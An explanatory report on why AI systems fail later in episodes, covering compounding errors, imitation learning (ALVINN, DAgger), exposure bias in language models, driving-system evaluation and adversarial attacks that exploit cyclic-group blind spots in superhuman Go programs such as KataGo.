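# How AI performance falls when an episode moves into unfamiliar situations

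## What the pattern is and how it is measured

Some AI systems do well early in a game or task, while the situation resembles their training data, and worse once it no longer does. In August 2025, Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, played four games of chess against OpenAI's o3 in an exhibition tournament. Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that Kimi K2 played good moves for as long as it could follow known opening theory. After that, it forfeited all four games by proposing illegal moves, and no game lasted more than eight moves.

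The drop in performance is easier to observe than to explain. By the time an AI system encounters an unfamiliar situation, it has often also made some mistakes, built up a long record of its actions and reached a harder part of the task. Any of these could lower performance on its own.

An episode is one complete run at a task or game, from its starting state to success, failure or a cut-off. A step is one decision or action within the episode, such as a chess move, a button press or a terminal command. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations and actions. A situation is familiar if it closely resembles the training data and unfamiliar if it does not; the usual terms in papers are "within-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". A language model's context is the text and images it can read when it chooses its next step. The harness is the software around the model that feeds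 it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

The relevant measure is the per-step error rate, which is the chance that the next step is wrong, given that the episode has reached it. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail, calls this the hazard. For example, if 60 of 100 chess games reach move 20, and the model errs on that move in 6 of them, the error rate at move 20 is 10%, because the 40 games that ended earlier do not count.

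When an episode continues after an error, researchers also have to decide how to score the later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) scored each step from the state the model had reached, so a model whose running total was already wrong still got credit for adding the next number correctly.

### Why long episodes fail more often at a constant error rate

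Suppose a system gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and can never repair an error. Its chance of an error-free run over t steps is p^t. If p = 0.99, that chance is about 90% over 10 steps and 37% over 100.

The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a stated level s, usually 50%. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives

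t = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a per-step success rate of p = 0.99, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is 693. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon about ten times as long but raises single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A success rate that falls as episodes get longer does not prove that the system becomes less reliable during an episode. A system that succeeds on 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step tasks may be as reliable at its hundredth step as at its first.

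Sinha and colleagues adopted the formula's assumptions for illustration, then found in their own experiments that accuracy does not stay constant. The assumption of no recovery seems to be a usable approximation for current agents (models that act over many steps with tools). *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified the mistakes in failed trajectories and found that agents rarely catch and correct the first one. In about 43% of the failed runs, though, no single mistake was decisive and the failure built up gradually, which is a poor fit for a formula that treats a single mistake as the cause of failure.

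Real data add another difficulty, as the debate over AI agents' "half-life" shows. The research organisation METR had measured how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, with length defined as the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fits those results about as well as METR's own curve. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after the analyst Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found a declining hazard for every model. Taken at face value, a declining hazard means that agents become more reliable the further they get into a task, which is the opposite of late failure.

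A falling average error rate need not mean that the rate falls within any task, for a reason Ord had already given in a footnote. Suppose half the tasks in a test have a 0.1% error rate at every step and the other half have 5%. At the first step, the average error rate is about 2.6%. After 50 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and the surviving episodes are nearly all easy ones, so the average is below 0.5% even though the rate within each task hasn't changed.

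Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the footnote's claim that neither kind of curve in common use, however well measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Success rates at the end of tasks are the wrong data for this question. Zhao instead proposes recording whether a run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and giving the model the same opening steps in a short task and a long one.

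Zhao tested this on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds the next. A 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The error rate at a given step can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, so comparing short tasks with long ones can mislead even when the early steps are identical.

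### Four explanations for an error rate that rises

McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, covered the same tournament and guessed that the openings make sense because the models regurgitate them, and that the serious errors show up later. That may well be right, but unfamiliarity is only one possible cause of the later errors. By the twelfth move, the system's own mistakes may also have piled up, the context may have grown long or lost information, or the moves may be harder for anyone. Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

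The effect of familiarity can be measured by comparing how a system performs from a familiar state and from an unfamiliar one, with the rules, the request and the point in the episode unchanged. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) did roughly this with chess models whose training games were known, opening some games with 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player instead of familiar sequences. The models failed more often as the starting positions became less familiar. Longer openings also lengthen the input, so comparing random and familiar openings of equal length better isolates the effect of familiarity.

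Measuring the effect of accumulated mistakes requires comparing a model's accuracy after an error-free history with its accuracy after a faulty one. Sinha and colleagues rewrote a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, keeping the original format. If accuracy at a late turn is low even after an error-free history, the length of the context is a likely cause. Any further drop in accuracy as the share of errors rises comes from self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

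*The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted errors into matched histories in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that the success rate fell by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The paper did not rely on counting errors in ordinary runs because AI agents make more errors and succeed less often on harder tasks, so errors and failure would be correlated even if the errors did no harm.

A mistake also leaves traces in both the agent's history and the world. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents in the middle of a task and edited the history and the world separately. In one test, an agent had entered a wrong value. Success fell from 50% to 44% when the researchers added a record of a completed correction to the agent's history but left the wrong value in place. A test that cleans the history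 but ignores the state of the world can therefore make past mistakes look harmless or a repair look harmful.

Memory is hard to test because it can fail in two opposite ways. One is that too much text lowers performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Even a small addition can matter. In a further experiment by Zhao on Qwen3-8B, longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the damage to the early steps, though they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words).

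Keeping too little text also hurts performance. *T1* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer terminal, describes a training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the history failed, and the software kept only a short fragment. Agents then repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Comparing full and trimmed context at the same state of the task isolates the effect of memory, but the comparison needs more than one trimmed version. In *Long-Horizon Embodied Decision-Making via Multimodal Memory Compression* (2026), giving an agent ten turns of history instead of none improved accuracy by 17%, but accuracy began to fall beyond about 15 turns. A researcher who tested only two lengths could therefore conclude that memory helps or that it hurts, depending on whether they chose zero and ten turns or 15 and 30.

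Performance could also fall because the late steps are harder. To check this, researchers can have people, or a specialised program such as a chess engine, take the same steps from the same states. The drop in this baseline's performance estimates how much of the system's drop comes from the task. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used both an engine and a program that picks legal moves at random. The engine also lost more per move in strange positions than in standard ones, so some of the language models' decline there plausibly comes from the difficulty of the positions.

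Without such a control, differences in task difficulty can reverse the apparent result. Earlier work on coding agents had found that failed trajectories are much longer than successful ones, which suggests that longer runs are more likely to fail. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 agents and found that harder tasks produce longer trajectories whether or not the agent succeeds. When it compared successes and failures on the same task, the failed trajectories were shorter.

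One cause can also lead to another. A mistake can carry a system into a state that its training never covered, and the attempt to recover adds more text to its context. A late failure can therefore have several causes at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes. This applies to both a car drifting out of its lane and an agent halfway through a programming job.

### Judging familiarity when the training data are secret

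Familiarity is the hardest of the four to measure because it is defined in terms of the training data, which outsiders cannot inspect for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque subjects. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025.

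Even with disclosure, someone would still have to decide how similar a situation must be to count as familiar. For example, a chess position that nobody has ever reached may differ from a famous one by a single pawn.

Researchers estimate familiarity with proxies, such as how often a situation appears in a public database. Pleiss and colleagues treated a chess position as familiar if it occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players, because a position that common probably appeared in the training data of a model trained on large amounts of public text. A high count is good evidence that a position is familiar, but a count of zero is much weaker evidence that it is unfamiliar, so they put positions that were absent from the database but still looked like ordinary chess into an intermediate class.

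Release dates can also help identify unfamiliar situations. A game, puzzle or code repository that appeared after a model's training ended cannot have been in the training data, but parts of it may have been. A new platform game still has platforms, and new software usually borrows from old software. The method also depends on knowing when training ended, including any later rounds.

For their least familiar class of positions, Pleiss and colleagues put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, keeping only valid positions. Hardly any of these could arise in a human game. Scattering the pieces also changes the balance of material and the tactics, and the researchers accept that their design cannot fully separate novelty from difficulty. They therefore put more weight on illegal moves than on weak ones, since the rules that make a move legal are the same in every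 position.

The remaining stand-in for unfamiliarity is a known task that has been deliberately altered, keeping most of its structure but changing a condition that normally holds. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) did this with 11 tasks and found that language models of the time did consistently and substantially worse on the altered versions. Because the two versions share so much, this method comes closest to changing only familiarity, but the altered version may also be harder for people, so it needs its own baseline.

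It can also understate the problem. *Reasoning or Reciting?* gives the example of a model that has memorised a logic puzzle about dogs and is then given a version about headphones. The model could map "headphones" back to "dogs", recall the answer and pass without reasoning about the new premises.

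## A driver trained by imitation that drifts off the road

In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van from camera images. It is a useful first case because two of the four explanations for late failure hardly apply. The version that learned from a human driver chose each steering direction from the current image alone, so it had no growing context, and a road doesn't generally get harder as the drive goes on. The other two explanations are unfamiliar situations and the system's own mistakes, which are linked in driving because steering mistakes take the car into situations it hasn't learned to handle.

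Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the network without a human driver, using 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the steering direction that would bring the van to the centre of the road. The van's position varied across the images, so some showed the road from off centre. The trained network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

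In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reports that a network trained on artificial images of gently curving roads performed badly at a sharp curve. The paper also describes the switch to learning from a human driver. While a person drove the van, the network received each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, as its input and the person's steering direction at that moment as the correct output. Researchers call this method behaviour cloning, which means fitting a model to recorded pairs of situations and expert actions.

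A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no views from near the edge and no examples of steering back. A network that drives for itself will sometimes stray, and it then has no example to imitate. Pomerleau noted in the 1989 report that the training must also show how to return to the centre after a mistake.

Pomerleau generated the missing cases in software. The program shifted each camera image left and right in steps of 0.25 metres, up to 1.75 metres each way, which gave 14 extra views from beside the driver's line. It moved nearby parts of the picture more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also corrected the steering direction for each shift, so the network could learn to recover from drifts that the driver had never made.

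Long straight stretches caused a different problem, because the network would learn to steer straight ahead and lose its ability to handle curves. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a varied store of 200 road scenes and, for each new image, replaced 15 of them with that image and its shifted copies. After about five minutes of training at roughly 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separately trained networks handled a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway for up to half a mile. Pomerleau did not report a run without the shifted images, so the paper doesn't show how much of the success was due to them.

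### How one error can cost the rest of the run

Two decades later, *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the extra loss from imitation can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a learner drives for T steps. In states the expert visits, it chooses a wrong action with probability e at each step. Each wrong action counts as one lost step.

Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The chance that the first error falls on step t is therefore at most e. After that error, the learner may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. The figure e carries no information about such places, so in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong. An error at step t then costs T − t + 1 steps, counting the step itself. Multiplying each cost by its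 probability and adding up over all T steps gives

e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 50.5 lost steps. A learner that repaired every error immediately would lose e·T = 1 step. Without such repair, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the maximum loss. At e = 0.001, a run of 100 steps loses up to 5.05 steps and a run of 200 loses up to 20.1.

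A learner's performance can be this bad. Imagine 100 equally likely roads, each with a single trouble spot, at step 1 on the first road, step 2 on the second and so on. A learner that goes wrong only at the trouble spots, and never recovers, has an error rate of 1% when tested along the expert's route. When it drives for itself, it is lost on 1% of the roads at step 1, on half of them by step 50 and on all of them by step 100. Its error rate rises steadily through the episode even though the learner has not changed.

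The derivation does not assume that errors are independent. If they are, and occur at a constant 1% per step, the expected loss is about 37 steps instead of 50.5. The derivation does assume that e is the same at every step, that no step can add more than one unit of loss, and that losses are measured relative to the expert. The result is often written as T²e because e may be an average over the run, and the errors could all fall at the start. For example, a learner that always fails on step 1 and never on the expert's later states has an average error rate of 1% over 100 steps, but it loses all 100.

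All of this describes a worst case. The view from a car 20 centimetres off centre is still much like the usual one, so the learner may well steer back. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, advises reading T as the time over which one mistake can keep doing harm, which may be much shorter than the drive.

### Having the expert label the learner's mistakes

The obvious remedy is to collect expert advice in the places where the learner actually ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It trains a policy, meaning a rule that maps each situation to an action, in a loop:

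1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy.
3. The expert labels each state that the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner does not carry out these corrections during the run.
4. The new examples join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.
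5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the policy that does best on a validation test is the result.

Pomerleau had to guess which off-centre views the network would need. Here, the learner's own driving selects them.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear model steered the kart, updating five times a second from a shrunken screen image. With behaviour cloning, performance did not improve as the human expert supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. Bagnell reports that a kart trained by behaviour cloning on the same number of expert examples fell three to four times per lap.

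This comparison isolates the cause well because the track, the model and the amount of expert advice were the same, and only the states that the advice covered differed. Bagnell also rules out two common causes of failure in machine learning. The linear model was good enough for the task, since DAgger succeeded with it. Behaviour cloning had not merely memorised its training data, since it did almost as well on held-out recordings. The falls happened because the learner's own errors led it into states that its training had not covered.

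In a second experiment, learners imitated a planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner trained only on its play had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's training runs included those positions, and its best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

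The theoretical guarantee improves as well. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u·T, at least one of the policies that DAgger has produced loses at most

u·T·e + a constant

more than the expert. With u = 1, e = 0.01 and T = 100, the main term is 1 lost step, as if the learner repaired every error at once. With u = 10 it is 10.

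In this formula, e is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the learners visited, including the awkward ones, so it differs from the e in the earlier formula. A model too simple to handle both normal driving and recovery would have a high e, and the guarantee would be of little use. The guarantee also requires a "no-regret" training method, meaning one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Mathematicians can prove this property for linear models and some others, and Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well without the proof.

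Mistakes must be recoverable too. If one wrong turn sends a car over a cliff, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the loss is again quadratic in T. Someone also has to supply the labels, which is easy in a racing game but harder when a learner with a poor policy controls a real car.

### When longer episodes do not cost more

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain behaviour cloning. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), Foster and colleagues weakened that argument in 2024 when they found that behaviour cloning can need no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one, and that under the same conditions no interactive method does better in the worst case.

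The analysis takes a whole trajectory as the unit. Suppose the learner chooses among N possible policies, one of which is the expert's, and sees n complete demonstrations by an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. A policy that fits all n demonstrations has a chance of roughly ln(N)/n of departing from the expert anywhere on a new run. If a whole episode can cost at most R, the expected loss is at most about

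R·ln(N)/n

This expression does not include the number of steps. The two results are compatible because the older one assumes a given error rate per step and does not address how much data it takes to reach that rate. On the 100 roads with one trouble spot each, a learner with a 1% error rate per step departs from the expert on every road, so its failure rate over whole trajectories is 100%.

This result depends on three conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, it must train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action, and the total cost R must not grow with the episode length T. If every lost step adds one unit to the total, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still slower than growth with the square of T. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*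 (2026) compares these bounds.

The learner must also share what it learns across steps. If it has to learn the right action separately for every state at every step, ln(N) grows with T and the loss is again quadratic in T. *Learning When to Stop* notes that in this setting a learner cannot avoid quadratic dependence in the worst case, even if it can question the expert.

Steering breaks another condition, because a learner cannot match a steering angle to the last decimal place the way it can match a chess move, so some error is always present. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the loss can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is much faster than quadratically. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a small disturbance die away on their own.

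The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations, so the learner can't tell which one it is controlling. Each system has an expert whose actions keep it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert closely makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then multiply. In a simulation of such a system, random or zero control inputs gave larger errors at first than the learned policies, but those errors did not accumulate, and in the end these inputs did better than every learned policy.

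The theorem covers smooth policies that map the current state to an action, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary behaviour cloning works with limited compounding of errors if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path and the expert's actions keep the system stable. Pomerleau's shifted images look like an early, informal version of this idea. But for systems that are unstable without control, no method or class of policy can guarantee success from expert trajectories alone.

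Another remedy is action chunking, in which a robot predicts a short sequence of actions and carries them out without checking its camera in between. Nearly all large robot-learning projects now use it. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that chunking reduces compounding errors, but not mainly because the robot makes fewer decisions. On 90 simulated tasks, they had a robot make a new decision at every step, using an observation several steps old. It performed as well as a robot that used chunking, or better, and acting on older observations often reduced compounding errors just as much.

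### Exposure bias in text models

Training a language model to predict the next token of text that people wrote is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. When the model generates text, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. In language models, the resulting drift is called exposure bias. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe how small inaccuracies compound until the sequence no longer resembles the training data. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured is a related effect.

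Ross and colleagues had already tried DAgger on a small problem of this type. Their program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue to the next. It read 83.6% of letters correctly after training in which the previous letter was always right, and 85.5% after DAgger had trained it on its own guesses. Without the previous letter as a clue, it read 82% correctly. The gain from DAgger was much smaller than in the kart game, probably because a wrong guess affected only a small part of the input and the program could still use the picture of the next letter to recover.

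The horizon-free result applies in principle to text models too, so exposure bias needs an explanation. Rohatgi and colleagues trace it to models that cannot represent their target exactly, for example because a small model is imitating a large one or because a driver sees things that the camera doesn't record. They proved that in such cases the error of next-token prediction can exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. No training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token avoids this, including those used in interactive imitation. A method without this weakness exists in theory, but it is computationally impractical.

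The expert's own mistakes are another possible cause. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who takes a random wrong action at a fixed rate, and a learner that should perform as well as the expert would without those slips. At a rate of 1%, only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps contains no slip. The number of recorded demonstrations the learner needs grows exponentially with their length. If the learner can instead ask the same expert about states it has reached itself, the number of rounds it needs grows no faster than about the square of the length.

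Sriraman and colleagues supported this with experiments on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems. A student model that received feedback on its own attempts did much better than one that copied recorded answers when the teacher was noisy, but about equally well when the teacher was clean. The value of DAgger-style training therefore depends on the quality of the demonstrations as well as the length of the task. Internet text is full of errors, and no model represents its distribution exactly, so the horizon-free guarantee is a weak reason to expect language models not to drift.

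### Testing drivers on recordings

This affects how driving systems should be tested. An open-loop test runs the system on recorded drives and compares its planned path with the one the human took. The next image comes from the human's drive whatever the system decided. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the system's decisions affect what it sees next. An open-loop test roughly measures e, the error rate on the expert's states, and two systems with the same e can drive very differently.

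In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues noted that offline results may not adequately explain the actual performance of drivers that work from camera images, as *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) recounts. Later work supports them for one open-loop score, plain displacement error, which is the distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found no reliable correlation between that distance and closed-loop driving scores.

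Better-designed open-loop scores track closed-loop performance more closely. The same paper collected published results for eight systems on NAVSIM, an open-loop test that also scores progress and safety, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress component alone and only 0.45 for the collision component. Very cautious systems ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points in closed-loop driving for being slow or running out of time. The sample is small, and a rank correlation doesn't show how often even the best system leaves the road.

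*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving models both open-loop and closed-loop on the same scenarios. The model with the largest open-loop error also drove worst in the closed-loop test, which suggests that open-loop tests can detect a poor system if the scenarios are varied and difficult. The two tests did not rank the stronger models consistently.

Recent surveys treat open-loop scores as useful but secondary. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls them auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the car can recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the surroundings react to the car.

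The gap between open-loop and closed-loop scores can reflect more than drift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists the change of states as only one of four reasons the scores disagree. Open-loop scores also penalise sensible manoeuvres that the human driver happened not to choose, and they usually leave out other road users' reactions and traffic violations. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking. To find out how much of a system's failure comes from unfamiliar states, researchers would have to keep the road and the model the same and change only which states the training covers, as Ross and colleagues did with the kart.

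## Superhuman Go programs in positions they rarely met

The strongest Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, so their own moves determine which positions they train on, as the learner's own driving does in DAgger. This should leave fewer gaps than imitating a human, as Pomerleau's network did with a driver who stayed near the centre of the road. But self-play still covers only the positions that two copies of the same program tend to reach. In 2022, researchers found a type of position outside that range in which a program far stronger than any human loses to an opponent that a novice can beat.

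In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

### How the programs choose a move

Go programs of this kind combine two neural networks with a search. The policy network assigns each legal move a probability, with higher probabilities for moves that look promising. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, evaluates it, and updates the estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition is called a visit. More visits can correct a poor first estimate, but because the networks guide the search, a serious error in the value network can mislead it too.

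The networks in Google DeepMind's AlphaGo trained on 30 million moves by human experts before they improved through self-play, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. In March 2016, the program beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

Lee won the fourth game after move 78, which Google said had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes tweets in which Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, said AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79, when its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate did not drop sharply until move 87, and AlphaGo later resigned.

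The game fits the pattern of late failure, but it doesn't show whether unfamiliarity was the cause. An improbable move doesn't necessarily lead to a position unlike those in training, and a very good move also makes the position harder for the opponent. From move 79 on, AlphaGo was also dealing with the effects of its own mistake.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. Its policy network learns to match the results of its search, and its value network learns to predict who will win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to find KataGo's weaknesses.

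The adversary started with random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but they did not need access to its weights. At first the adversary would have lost almost every game to the full program, so training began against an early version of KataGo. As the adversary improved, the researchers switched to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

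The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, by getting it to pass when passing lost the game. A rule against early passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the rule in place, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won by capturing a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that loops around and joins up with itself.

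In one typical game, the adversary played badly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that would normally count as lost. KataGo's stones formed a loop around it. From move 74, the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the loop from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues say that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving moves.

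The adversary beat KataGo at every search setting, including when the researchers removed the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary is a much weaker player. A Go novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

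More search helps. An expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten. But in five such positions from games it had lost at a million visits per move, it chose a losing move even after a billion visits.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes Pelrine as a strong amateur. Without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The method also worked against Leela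 Zero, a separately trained program.

### Why KataGo's estimate stays high until the end

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. It is reasonable at first, since KataGo has a winning position against a weak player, but it becomes a serious error as the adversary gets closer to capturing the loop.

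Pairs of almost identical positions give the best evidence that the loop itself causes the error. Wang and colleagues broke the loop by changing the colour of one or two stones, or by moving one stone a single space. This didn't change the best move, the player in the lead or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

This comparison holds difficulty nearly constant, so harder late positions can't explain the result. Accumulated mistakes and lost memory can't explain it either, because the network evaluated each position on its own. The comparison is much stronger evidence than AlphaGo's fourth game, but it comes from a handful of positions.

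The researchers also compared activity inside the network. A few channels at layer 26, each of which covers the whole board, differed strongly when the loop was broken. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same channels. Wang and colleagues caution that the fault may begin in an earlier layer, so these channels are only a place to look for an explanation.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that information about liberties may travel around the loop without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks, Wu adds that cyclic groups are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. These explanations are compatible, since training could leave a faulty counting method in place if it works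 on ordinary groups and loops seldom occur.

Such errors have other causes besides rarity. Go programs also struggle with ladders, long forced chases across the board that are often the first tactic a beginner learns. KataGo handles them with the help of a separate hand-coded module.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against an updated version that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so the two versions seem to have somewhat different weaknesses.

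Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. One defence was KataGo's own training, which by then included more hand-picked cyclic positions. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer then added positions from this attack to the training, but another adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

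The researchers also found a "gift" attack, which doesn't use a loop. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search. This weakness, too, involves something that ordinary games rarely test. According to the developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, the exact form of the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions.

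Another defence alternated training between KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against, but the last adversary still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

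KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board and might therefore fail to recognise a large loop. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached the level of top human players, but a cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness does not require convolution. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent that is always a copy of the program may discourage exploration.

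The network's design still seems to affect how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined transformer blocks with the blocks Go programs normally use. An adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%, and the average squared error in recognising circular patterns fell from 2.58 to 1.07. The nine-round experiment is a reason for caution about such gains, because a program can resist every attack it has met and still lose to the next one.

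The weakness may persist. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb". Ke described messy, senseless-looking play that gradually wears the program down and works even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This resembles Pelrine's method, but a remark on a livestream is much weaker evidence than a series of recorded games against a known version of a program.

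### Drifting into unfamiliar positions and being steered there

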